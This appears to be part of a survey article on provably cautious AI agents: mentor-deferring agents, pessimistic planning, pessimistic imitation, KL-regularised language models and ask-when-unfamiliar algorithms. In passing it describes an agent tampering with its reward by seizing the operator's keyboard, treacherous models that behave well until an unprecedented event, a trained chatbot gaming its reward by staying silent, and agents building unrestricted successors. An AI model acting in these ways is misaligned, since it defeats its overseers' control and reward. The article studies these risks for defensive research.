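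Kosoy recognized that relying on a mentor may only shift the problem to whoever first had to learn about the traps. She suggested that humanity has survived partly because, in its environment, one person or small group has seldom been able to ruin everything. Each human life has therefore been somewhat like an episode, after which the next learner starts afresh. A critic replied that people have avoided some dangers, such as nuclear war and the destruction of the ozone layer, by thinking ahead. Kosoy answered that her notion of learning includes using knowledge from earlier generations, but agreed that the assumption about the environment still needed a proper formulation.

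Another critic asked whether delegation is safer than having a person review everything the agent does, or just takes less work. Kosoy replied that the existing version is roughly a conservative form of review that takes less work. A later proposal of hers, timeline-driven delegative reinforcement learning, still depends on people behaving well in certain ways. For instance, they have to give well-calibrated estimates of the chances of success, as a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* points out.

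By 2023 Kosoy's main proposal for learning human values had changed from delegation to Physicalist Superimitation, a hypothetical protocol for an AI that learns its user's values and acts on them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, which describes the protocol, still lists traps among the unsolved problems, along with the case where the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses. As of April 2026, Kosoy's recent posts dealt with other parts of learning theory, such as decisions under models that leave some probabilities unspecified and predictions that may name several answers at once.

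Plaut and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers that use outside help to bound regret on reward in MDPs with traps: Kosoy's and one by Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues. Both papers were published in 2019 and assume a finite number of states.

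## The pessimistic agent

Mentee asks its mentor less and less, and nothing then stops it from taking a fatal action on its own. In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter presented a pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It also asks less and less, but it judges its plans by the worst result it considers plausible. Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that it will probably never be the first to cause a disaster, even if nobody has told it what counts as one. Unlike Kosoy's agent, it doesn't need a world with finitely many states.

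### Planning for the worst plausible world

Like Mentee, the agent keeps one posterior over world-models and another over the policies its mentor might be following. Before it plans, it selects world-models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest expected reward among the selected models. The agent adopts the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

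In the frozen river example, Mentee drives onto the ice because an 80 per cent chance of 0.9 is worth more than the bridge's certain 0.6. With β = 0.9, a pessimistic robot with the same beliefs must also consider the world where the ice breaks, so it gives the ice a pessimistic value of 0 and takes the bridge. With β = 0.7, the robot considers only the world where the ice holds, because that world's 80 per cent probability is enough, and it drives onto the ice as Mentee does.

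The design reverses an earlier one by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, whose agent judged each plan by its best plausible result to encourage exploration. Matthias Heger had already proposed planning for the worst case in known MDPs in 1994, but Chris Gaskett found in 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Later methods considered only worlds within some margin of error of an estimated MDP. Cohen and Hutter object that an agent can have good estimates for every state only if it has already observed the failures it is supposed to avoid.

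### When the agent defers

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent needs its mentor to show it anything better. On each step, it decides whether to defer as follows:

1. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random from its two posteriors.
2. It calculates the value that this mentor policy would have in this world.
3. It draws a positive random number, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2.
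4. It defers if the mentor's value exceeds its own best pessimistic value by more than that number.

It also defers whenever its best pessimistic value is 0, meaning that every policy is worthless in at least one world it has kept.

Suppose the robot thinks its mentor is equally likely to always cross on the ice or always take the bridge. With probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, it draws the world where the ice holds and the mentor who uses it. That mentor would get 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the robot can count on, and the random number is below 0.3 with probability 0.15. No other draw gives the mentor more than the robot can count on, so the robot defers with probability 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. If the mentor then takes the bridge, the robot rules out the mentor who always crosses on the ice and has no further reason to ask about the ice. If the mentor crosses on the ice and it holds, the robot rules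 out the world where it breaks and uses the ice from then on.

Unlike Mentee, which asks its mentor when it expects to learn something, the pessimistic agent asks when the mentor might earn more reward than it would. Because of the random number, the agent is more likely to defer when the mentor's possible advantage is larger, but even a tiny advantage gives some chance of deferring.

Cohen and Hutter also require that the real reward never drop below some small positive amount, such as 0.01. The agent isn't given this bound, so it still considers worlds where the reward is 0. But because it never observes a reward of 0, it eventually has at least one policy with a positive pessimistic value, and the lack of such a policy no longer causes it to defer to the mentor.

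### At least as good as the mentor

The performance results assume that the agent's lists of world-models and mentor policies include the true ones. Both lists may be infinite, and the list of world-models can contain every computable environment. When the true ones are included, with probability 1, the agent's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and in the limit its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's from the same history.

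The proof uses the fact that every world-model either comes to predict the agent's experience as well as the true model does or loses all its weight. The models the agent keeps are therefore eventually accurate about whatever it regularly does, including following the mentor. Suppose the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's by some fixed margin. The true world-model and the true mentor policy never lose all their weight, so the agent would keep sampling them and deferring to the mentor. Its models would become accurate about the mentor's next few steps, and since it maximises pessimistic value, it would copy any steps that increased reward. The mentor's advantage would then have to lie further and further in the future, where discounting would eventually shrink it below the fixed margin.

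Neither result has a rate, so a designer can't tell from them how long the agent needs its mentor.

### Why the agent does not go first

The safety theorem concerns events. An event, written E, is a set of histories that end in an action, such as all the histories in which the robot has just driven onto ice. Cohen and Hutter call their result the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. It gives a lower limit on the probability that, over its whole life, the agent never takes the action that makes E happen for the first time:

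1 − (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ))

Here

- μ is the true environment, and w(μ) is the prior probability the agent gives it,
- μ_E is an imaginary environment that matches μ exactly until E happens and pays 0 on every later step,
- c_E is the prior probability of μ_E divided by that of μ, and
- β is the share of its beliefs that the agent's chosen models must cover.

If E happens, the mentor probably took the action that caused it. So if the mentor never causes E, E will probably never happen.

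The proof depends on μ_E being on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem covers any event that a program can recognise within slightly tighter limits, because a program for μ_E can run μ and check for E at every step.

As long as E has not happened, μ and μ_E predict the same percepts, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights. The models that the agent leaves out have a total weight below 1 − β, so it must keep μ_E whenever the weight of μ_E is above 1 − β. Any policy that causes E on the next step then has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent therefore does not cause E, because it prefers any policy with a positive value and defers to the mentor if there is none.

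Misleading observations could still lower the weight of μ, and with it the weight of μ_E, so far that the agent drops μ_E. Suppose w(μ) is 0.5 and c_E is 0.001, so that μ_E starts with a weight of 0.0005. To keep the risk to at most 1 per cent, the formula requires 1 − β = 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.000005, or β = 0.999995. The agent can then drop μ_E only if the weight of μ_E falls to a hundredth of its starting value, which means that the weight of μ falls from 0.5 to 0.005. One divided by the weight of μ behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It would have to grow from 2 to 200, and a gambler who starts with £2 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever having £200.

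This 1 per cent covers many disasters at once. If the weight of μ stays above 0.005, the agent keeps μ_E for every event that has not yet happened and has a c_E of at least 0.001. The designers don't have to list these events or know how to define them.

A dogmatic prior also makes an agent expect zero reward after an untried action, but that expectation comes from an unlucky choice of machine and keeps the agent following an arbitrary policy. The designer of the pessimistic agent wants it to have this expectation, and the mentor can remove it by causing E and continuing to receive reward.

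One corollary is that if a program can recognise actions the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent ever takes one goes to 0 as β approaches 1. Another is that the agent probably sees no use in causing an unprecedented event as a means to something else. For example, a robot that has never covered its own camera would give a pessimistic value of 0 to any plan that continued after it covered the camera.

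In an informal appendix, Cohen and Hutter apply this kind of reasoning to an agent that tampers with its own reward. Suppose an operator in Oxford types in the rewards. The agent may consider one world-model in which reward is whatever someone types at that keyboard, and another in which reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. Both fit the past equally well. A Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models values the seizure no more highly than its value under the second model, where the operators would presumably not be satisfied. Cohen and Hutter present this only as a plausible story about two models. In the forum post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen guessed that β could be much lower here than the theorem requires for preventing everyone's death.

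### A mentor who tosses a coin

The agent does not always become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter found a counterexample in which the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75.

The agent's value must eventually stay above any number below 0.75, so if it takes tails, it needs enough heads soon afterwards to compensate. Without taking more heads than tails, the best it can do is alternate between them, which is worth only about 0.737 when it starts from tails with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent must therefore take more heads than tails over some limited stretch after each tails. At this discount factor, the argument implies that at least 51 per cent of its actions are heads in the long run, whatever β is. Someone who watched for long enough could tell its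 actions from coin flips. This difference is desirable here, because it shows that the agent has learned that heads pays more.

But the example also exposes a weakness in the safety theorem. Let E be the event that an observer comparing a fair coin with one slightly biased towards heads becomes 99 per cent sure of the bias. E is easy to compute, so the theorem covers it. If the mentor took every action, E would probably never happen, but under the agent's policy it happens with probability 1. The two theorems are compatible only if, for β close to 1, the mentor usually takes the action that completes E. When one more head would complete E, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably choose tails or defer, and eventually it defers and the mentor's coin lands heads, completing E.

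The mentor makes an ordinary toss, but the agent's earlier choices have made that toss complete the event. A real mentor might likewise take a normally harmless action in a situation that the agent has made dangerous. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge this difficulty for their own agent, since each mentor starts from the situation that earlier policies have created.

### What the caution costs

The theorem doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones, so a treatment that no mentor has ever tried is as unprecedented as a poison. Reaching step 1,000,000 is also an event with a short description, and it happens whatever the agent does. If the agent keeps the model in which all reward stops at that step, every policy is worth 0 and the agent has to call its mentor. The theorem makes no exception for emergencies, so a robot that has never broken a window won't break one by itself to let somebody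 out of a fire.

Rohin Shah, commenting on the forum post, compared pessimism with proposals to penalise an AI system for having a large impact on the world. He doubted that any method that ignores what people value could both rule out every catastrophe and leave the system useful enough to compete with other approaches. Cohen had already conceded that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human. Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful in the paper's appendix, where they ask how often people miss patterns that are, given what they have seen, 99 per cent likely to be real. They answer, hesitantly, "very often", and expect a 99 per cent pessimistic agent to exploit such patterns. But β was 0.999995 in the worked example, and an agent that cautious can rely only on patterns it thinks have less than about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being false.

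An agent must be far more pessimistic than this to guard against complicated disasters. With a prior based on program length, c_E is 0.001 when the check for E adds about ten bits to the program for the world. If the check adds 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, c_E is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and limiting the risk to 1 per cent requires 1 − β to be below 10⁻³⁰³. An agent with β that close to 1 would consider an enormous number of bizarre worlds and might never stop asking.

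The theorem also does not cover a disaster that resembles something the mentor has already done. Once the mentor has driven on ice, the robot is free to do so too. "Driving on ice in March" may still be unprecedented, and the theorem applies to it separately, but the longer description has a smaller c_E. Delayed disasters are difficult too. Taking an action that will probably kill someone next year is an event when the agent takes it, but a program has to be able to recognise it as such within the limits on time and memory, and predicting a death is usually much harder than recognising one.

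The true environment must also be on the agent's list, but a list long enough to make this likely gives that environment a tiny prior weight, w(μ). Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could take the first N actions. The agent would then use its posterior after those steps as its new prior, which could give the true environment a substantial share. This works to the extent that the early steps rule out wrong models. They can't rule out a model that differs from the true environment only in situations the mentor has never entered.

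The agent also can't be run on any computer unless its list of models is very simple. The paper includes an algorithm that approximates it by examining every possible future up to the planning horizon. With two actions, two possible rewards and nothing else to observe, planning 44 steps ahead means examining 4⁴⁴ futures, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Cohen suggested replacing the search through world-models with an adversary, a second program that looks for a simple world-model that fits the past and in which the agent's plan turns out badly. This shortcut might lose the guarantee, because the adversary could miss the one relevant model.

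### Pessimism about what a person would do

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applied the same idea to an agent that only imitates its mentor. The agent has no reward and doesn't have to model the world. It keeps the most probable models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the mentor with the remaining probability. For example, if one model gives left 0.7 and right 0.3, and another gives each 0.5, the agent goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2.

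If the true model of the mentor is among those the agent keeps, the agent is never more likely than the mentor to choose a given action by itself. Cohen and colleagues prove that this limit probably holds at every step, and that an event that would be extremely unlikely under the mentor stays unlikely under the agent. They also prove that the cubes of the query probabilities have a finite expected sum, which permits infinitely many queries. For example, an agent that asked with probability 1/√t on step t would meet this condition and ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

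In the paper's toy test, the mentor chooses restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the mentor. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the mentor an average of roughly 487 times per run, and no client left. If the models start out equally likely, the theoretical limit on the sum of the cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to indicate how well the method works in practice. The mentor also exactly matched one of the imitator's models, which a real person would not.

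Commenters on the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* focused on how many times the agent must query the mentor. One critic imagined N equally likely models of the mentor, of which all but one are treacherous. The treacherous models imitate the mentor well enough on most decisions, but they all recommend the same catastrophic action on one decision that nobody can identify in advance. The agent then has to ask about all N decisions. The number of queries is therefore proportional to one over the true model's prior probability, which could be extremely small for a model of a person.

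Cohen agreed about the worst case but thought it unrealistic, at least early on, because most wrong models would make mistakes almost immediately and drop out together. Kosoy sketched a rule under which the agent asks the mentor only when the vote between two actions is close enough that treacherous models could have changed the result. If such models have a total prior probability of at most 0.01 and the true model has at least 0.0001, the agent needs on the order of 100 queries instead of 10,000. The critic accepted the calculation for a mentor who never acts at random, but thought there was a significant probability that the ratio of those two prior probabilities is 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

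### Language models

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument to language models. Developers first train a base model to predict text written by people, then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward. They commonly add a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by the KL divergence. This measures how strongly, on average, the new model's output indicates that it came from the new model rather than the base model. If the base model would write some sentence with probability 1/1,000, a new model that always writes it has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, from the base model.

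The KL penalty is less reassuring when the base model is a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person than it would be if the base model were the person, because in a new situation the imitator can't rule out behaviour that the person would never show. For every model of the person, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some unprecedented event E and then pursues maximum reward. Data from before E can't distinguish the two. Such pairs make the pessimistic agent safe, because it heeds the worse model, but they are dangerous here because a reward-seeking agent can wait for E and then behave like the reward-seeking model, to which the imitator gives a small probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that the KL penalty for doing this is roughly the number of bits needed to describe E, the reward function and one further quantity. More training data helps only by making simple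 unprecedented events rarer, and this happens extremely slowly.

They tested part of this on Mixtral, an openly available language model. A copy trained with reinforcement learning played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The original Mixtral played the student and also served as the base model. The teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole transcript of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With 10 nats, it said nothing some of the time. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, and staying silent added little after that.

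A behaviour that the base model produces once in 22,000 conversations adds about 10 nats of divergence from that model. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher's transcripts in 85 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89 per cent with the 20-nat version. The trained model exploited simple behaviour that its base model failed to rule out. This behaviour was at worst rude, and the researchers say both models were too weak to test the full theory.

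As a remedy, the researchers proposed using the pessimistic imitator as the base model. Suppose the person would never write a certain sentence, but one doubtful model among those the imitator keeps gives it a probability of 0.1, and an ordinary Bayesian average over the models gives it 0.001. If that average is the base model, a budget of 10 nats allows the sentence. The pessimistic imitator instead uses the lowest probability from any model it keeps. This is 0 if the true model is among them, so no finite budget allows the sentence. The language model would have to ask a person whenever it could not choose an action within its budget. Nobody knew how to build such an imitator at a realistic scale, so the researchers could not test it. They suggested using several separately trained models as a first approximation, but were reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible.

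*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a form of pessimism that developers can already train. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model predicts which answers people will prefer, and language models often learn to exploit its errors. A KL penalty limits this by keeping the language model close to its base model. Removing the penalty made results much worse with an ordinary reward model but improved them with a pessimistic one. This supports the idea that pessimism can replace closeness to a base model, but the result concerns the quality of answers, and the paper has no theorem about unprecedented events.

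### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen returned to the full agent in 2026 and simplified it. Their agent maximises ordinary expected reward, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L, although the real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has come to expect high rewards, trying something new could lower its reward far more than raise it. When the best value it can expect falls to −1 or lower, it defers to a mentor for that step. With L = 999,999, this happens if it assigns a probability of two in a million to every later reward being −L, even if it would otherwise get the maximum reward forever.

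The new safety theorem has no leftover risk and doesn't depend on w(μ), the prior probability of the true world. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor does. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant that is the same for every event. Each extra bit of description doubles the required L. The limit on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to L. With L at a million, a discount factor of 0.9 and w(μ) at 0.5, that limit is about 7 million steps. The 2020 agent had no finite limit of this kind. Its performance guarantee covered only one mentor, while the new agent learns to match the best of several.

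Most of the old objections remain. The agent is not computable, and it avoids harmless novelty as well as harmful novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more adventurous mentors would help with the second problem, if someone could verify that those mentors were safe. They also worry that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. Their theorem rules this out only if L is large enough for the shortest program that can recognise when such a successor is being built.

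## Avoiding catastrophe without a prior by asking about unfamiliar inputs

The pessimistic agent, like Mentee and Kosoy's agent, needs a list of hypotheses about the world that includes the true one. Plaut and colleagues designed an agent that has no hypotheses about the world. It learns to predict its mentor's actions, and it asks for help before doing anything that it has not seen the mentor do in a similar situation. They first posted the work in February 2024 and published a revised version in 2025. An earlier forum post on a related problem, *online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, had assumed that the learner's beliefs about the risks contain a grain of truth.

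The paper proves that an agent that asks the mentor on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the mentor's behaviour can follow any pattern, but can be nearly as safe as the mentor if that behaviour is simple enough to learn.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

On each step, the agent observes an input, a list of n numbers describing its situation. A delivery robot's input might be the thickness of the ice ahead, the temperature and the weight of its load. The agent then either chooses an action itself or queries the mentor, in which case the mentor's action takes effect.

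Each action's payoff is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run without one. For example, an agent with a payoff of 0.99 on each of 100 steps has a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. Multiplying the payoffs is valid even if the dangers on different steps are connected, because each payoff is conditional on surviving the earlier steps.

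The agent never sees a payoff. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody knows there was no crash, but not whether the chance of one was 1 per cent or 30 per cent. The agent's only feedback is the mentor's action on the steps where it asks, whereas in standard online learning the learner sees the right answer after every step.

The agent should survive nearly as often as its mentor would:

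regret = ln(product of the mentor's payoffs) − ln(product of the agent's payoffs)

If the mentor has a 99 per cent chance of surviving and the agent has a 98 per cent chance, the regret is about 0.01. A regret of 0.7 means that the agent is about half as likely to survive as the mentor. Subtracting one chance from the other would be a weaker test, because if the mentor's chance of survival goes to zero, so does the difference, whatever the agent does. The guarantee is only as good as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can find an almost perfectly safe mentor for a dangerous application, perhaps nobody should attempt it.

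To avoid catastrophe, the agent's total added risk has to go to zero. Sublinear regret only guarantees that the average added risk per step goes to zero, and catastrophe can still become certain. Suppose the agent adds a risk of one in a thousand on each of a million steps. Its total regret is about 1,000, which is only the square root of the number of steps, but its chance of surviving is 0.999 to the power of a million, or about 1 in 10⁴³⁴.

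The total risk can shrink as the horizon grows because, as with Kosoy's bound, each horizon has its own agent, and agents built for longer runs take more care on each step. The total for any single agent never shrinks during its run, since the agent cannot take back a risk it has already taken.

### Local generalization

The agent can't ask about every input, so it has to apply what the mentor did in one situation to others. Plaut and colleagues assume that this works for similar situations, and call the assumption local generalization. For any inputs x and x′ and any step t,

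|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here

- π(x) is the action the mentor would take at input x,
- μₜ(x, y) is the payoff of action y at input x on step t,
- ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, and
- L is a constant, which the agent does not need to know.

An agent at x that copies what the mentor did at x′ changes its chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′. If a doctor safely ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. With L at 0.01 per millimetre, ignoring the larger spot raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.001 compared with the doctor's own decision.

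The inequality also restricts where the mentor can switch from one action to another. Suppose the robot's mentor drives across a frozen river if the ice is at least 20 cm thick and takes the bridge if it is thinner. At 19.9 cm, the robot might copy the decision the mentor made at 20 cm, so crossing at 19.9 cm must be nearly as safe as taking the bridge. Careful mentors satisfy the inequality more easily than daring ones. If a guide always stops a metre short of a cliff, someone who copies the guide's last step from slightly further on is still safe. If the guide stops a centimetre short, the same small error is fatal, and L has to be about a hundred times larger.

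If the mentor always takes the safest action, local generalization follows from the more familiar assumption that each action's payoff changes by at most K per unit of distance between inputs. No action has a higher payoff at x′ than the one the mentor takes there. Moving from x′ to x can lower that action's payoff by at most K times the distance and raise another's by at most the same amount, so at x its payoff is at most 2K times the distance lower than the best action's.

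Much depends on how the input encodes the situation. Two photographs of a road junction may be almost identical except that the traffic light is green in one and red in the other. If the input is a list of pixel brightnesses, these photographs are close together, and copying the mentor's action from one to the other could kill somebody. Plaut and colleagues reply in a later paper that a better encoding would place the two situations far apart. They add that the agent doesn't need this encoding itself, as long as it has some way to learn how far the present input is from the relevant earlier ones. Programs that detect unfamiliar data already exist, but the detector must then pick up the differences that matter. If it misses the change in the traffic light, the agent will treat the red light as familiar and drive on.

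Some assumption like local generalization is necessary. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a mentor who takes action 0 everywhere except in one short, hidden interval of inputs, where they take action 1. Any action that differs from the mentor's is immediately fatal, which violates local generalization. Suppose the interval could be in any of 30,000 places, and the agent makes 1,000 queries while facing a million random inputs. The agent has at most about a 3 per cent chance of asking about an input in the interval. About 33 inputs will fall there, and an agent that hasn't found the interval will either take action 0 on them and die, or guess where to take action 1 and almost certainly die.

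### Why rare questions fail in general

With local generalization, a mistake on an input similar to a known one does little harm. But if the agent rarely asks its mentor, these mistakes can still add up to a catastrophe.

The proof uses two actions and random inputs between 0 and 1. It divides this range into equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action the mentor takes there. The mentor's action always has a payoff of 1, so the mentor is certain to survive. The other action also has a payoff of 1 at both ends of the section, but its payoff falls steadily towards the middle, as fast as L allows. Because both actions have a payoff of 1 at the border between two sections, the mentor can take different actions in neighbouring sections without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives the agent no information about any other.

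Suppose L is 1 and the agent makes 1,000 queries in a million steps. Divide the range into 2,000 sections. The agent makes no queries in at least 1,000 of them, and about half a million inputs fall in those. It can only guess there, so it takes the wrong action about 250,000 times. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 4,000, and 1 in 8,000 on average. But 250,000 such risks add up to about 31, so the agent's chance of surviving is about e⁻³¹, or three in a hundred trillion.

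The number of sections has to suit the number of queries. With 1,000 sections or fewer, the agent could ask once in each and make few errors afterwards. With a million sections, the drops in payoff would be so shallow that an agent wrong on every step would still have about a 78 per cent chance of surviving. Plaut and colleagues choose a number that grows faster than the number of queries but more slowly than the number of steps. Even the simpler rule of using twice as many sections as queries gives a total risk of about T/(32 × queries) when L is 1. If the share of steps with a query goes to zero, this total grows without limit, and the agent's chance of survival tends to zero. Knowing L or all the inputs in advance would not help the agent, because it still could not predict the coins.

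This theorem is less of a problem over realistic periods if the agent asks often. If it makes T^0.9 queries, or about 250,000 in a million steps, the total risk in this example is about 0.12, which leaves an 88 per cent chance of survival. That chance falls to 37 per cent after about 10¹⁵ steps. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that keeps asking on a tenth of its steps, but such an agent never becomes self-sufficient.

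### Mentors simple enough to learn

The mentor in the proof follows no pattern, so seeing some of their choices does not help the agent predict the rest. Real mentors are presumably more regular. The positive result uses two of learning theorists' measures of the complexity of a class of policies, both for policies that choose between two actions.

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class includes a policy for every possible combination of actions. For example, the class of rules "cross if the ice is at least c thick", with one rule for each c, has a VC dimension of 1. At any single thickness, some rules allow crossing and others don't, but no rule allows crossing at the smaller of two thicknesses and forbids it at the larger. Rules that allow crossing only between a lower and an upper limit have a VC dimension of 2. The 2,000 coins in the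 impossibility proof give a VC dimension of 2,000, and this number has to keep growing with T for the proof to work.

The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of errors that an adversary can force on even the best deterministic learner. The adversary picks inputs one at a time and reveals the right action after each prediction, but some policy in the class must fit all the answers. If there are 1,024 possible cut-offs for the ice, the Littlestone dimension is 10. Each time, the adversary asks about the middle of the remaining range and declares the learner wrong, which halves the range. If the cut-off can be any number between 0 and 1, the adversary can continue forever and the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is still 1.

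An adversary must choose inputs very precisely to keep hitting the middle of a shrinking range. Theorists can rule out such precision by requiring the inputs to be σ-smooth, meaning that no region receives more than 1/σ times the probability it would have under a uniform distribution. If σ is 0.1, a region that covers 1 per cent of the range has at most a 10 per cent chance of containing the next input.

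In standard online learning, sublinear regret is possible if the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are smooth. Plaut and colleagues prove that under either condition, an agent with a mentor and local generalization can make both its total regret and its rate of asking go to zero as the horizon grows.

### Hedge with questions

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a test of familiarity. The learner is Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1997. Hedge keeps a list of policies that the mentor might be following and gives each one a weight. If the class of policies is infinite, the designer first replaces it with a finite list that approximates it closely. On each step, the agent does the following:

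1. With a small probability p, it queries the mentor. It then lowers the weight of every policy on its list that would have chosen a different action.
2. If it has not queried, it draws a policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and considers the action that this policy recommends.
3. It searches its record for the nearest earlier input at which the mentor took that action. If none lies within a distance r, it queries the mentor and adds the input and the mentor's action to the record.
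4. Otherwise it takes the recommended action itself.

Suppose the robot's only input is the thickness of the ice, and the range from 0 to 1 represents 0 to 100 cm. For a run of a million steps, the formulas below give p = 0.1 and r = 0.0001, which is a tenth of a millimetre. If Hedge recommends crossing at 25.005 cm and the robot has recorded its mentor crossing at 25 cm, the robot crosses. At 25.4 cm it asks, unless it has recorded a crossing within a tenth of a millimetre of that thickness, because the distance test does not account for thicker ice being safer. A nearby input at which the mentor took the bridge does not count, since it gives no evidence that crossing the ice is safe.

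Kosoy's agent checks its intended action against every plausible hypothesis, whereas this one only measures a distance.

### Few errors, each of them cheap

Hedge limits how often the agent is wrong. Random queries are enough for Hedge to do this because they give a fair sample of the agent's predictions. Plaut and colleagues give a simple version of the argument in the later paper, which allows other learners in place of Hedge. If a learner makes at most 10 errors when it gets the right answer after every step, then a learner trained only on the steps with a random query makes at most 10 errors on those steps. Those steps are a random tenth of the total, so the expected number of errors over the whole run is at most 100.

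The bound for Hedge itself is looser. If its list has N policies and one of them is exactly the mentor's, the expected number of errors is at most (2 ln N)/p². With 1,000 policies and p = 0.1, the bound is just under 1,400 errors in a million steps.

The familiarity test limits the harm from each error. The agent acts alone only when the mentor has taken the same action at some input within distance r of the current one. By local generalization, the action's payoff is at most L × r below that of the action the mentor would take now. If L is 1 and r is 0.0001, each error adds at most 0.0001 to the total risk, so 100 errors add at most 0.01 and 1,400 add at most 0.14.

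The agent needs both parts. With only Hedge, it might make 100 errors in a million steps, but the first could be fatal. With only the familiarity test, it could be wrong on every step, and a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe on each of a million steps adds up to an expected 100 catastrophes.

The proof must still show that the familiarity test doesn't produce too many queries. Only about 10,000 inputs fit into the range if they all lie more than r apart, but queries can be closer together than that, because the agent may query right beside an earlier input if the mentor took a different action there. Plaut and colleagues therefore count two kinds of query separately. If Hedge recommended the wrong action, the query counts towards Hedge's errors, which are already limited. If Hedge recommended the right action, the new input must lie more than r from every earlier one in the record with the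 same action, so there can be only about 10,000 such inputs for each action. Most of the queries in this example are the 100,000 random ones.

### The price of more dimensions

For inputs with n numbers, Plaut and colleagues choose r and p so that, apart from constants and logarithms,

- regret is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)), and
- the number of queries is at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

Both rates deteriorate quickly as n grows. For a million steps, and again leaving out constants and logarithms, the figures are as follows:

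| Numbers in each input | Distance r | Errors | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 16 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.93 | 970,000 |

When each input consists of ten numbers, the agent asks the mentor on 72 per cent of steps, and the guarantee still allows its chance of survival to be as low as 59 per cent of the mentor's. Reducing the regret to 0.01 would take 10⁴² steps. Even in one dimension, the regret formula omits a logarithm that is about 14 at a million steps, and including it would raise the regret from 0.01 to 0.14. The regret is also multiplied by L, by the VC or Littlestone dimension, and by 1/σ.

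A space with more dimensions has far more room for unfamiliar inputs. On a line of length 1, about 10,000 inputs fit with gaps of 0.0001 between them. In ten dimensions, the number is on the order of 10⁴⁰. The agent can't ask about them all, so it has to treat inputs as familiar when they are 0.27 apart, which is like applying a decision about ice 40 cm thick to ice 13 cm thick. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, so the bound gives no useful assurance for an agent that measures distances between raw images.

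These are worst-case figures. If the robot keeps meeting the same few kinds of situation, it soon stops finding unfamiliar inputs, even if each input consists of many numbers. The designer could then use a smaller r without causing many more queries. But the theorem does not show how much real inputs cluster in this way.

Both bounds also grow in proportion to the number of actions. With more than two actions, the agent runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each, and each copy learns to predict whether the mentor would take that action. With 20 actions, the limit on queries in one dimension rises from 100,000 to two million, which is more than the number of steps.

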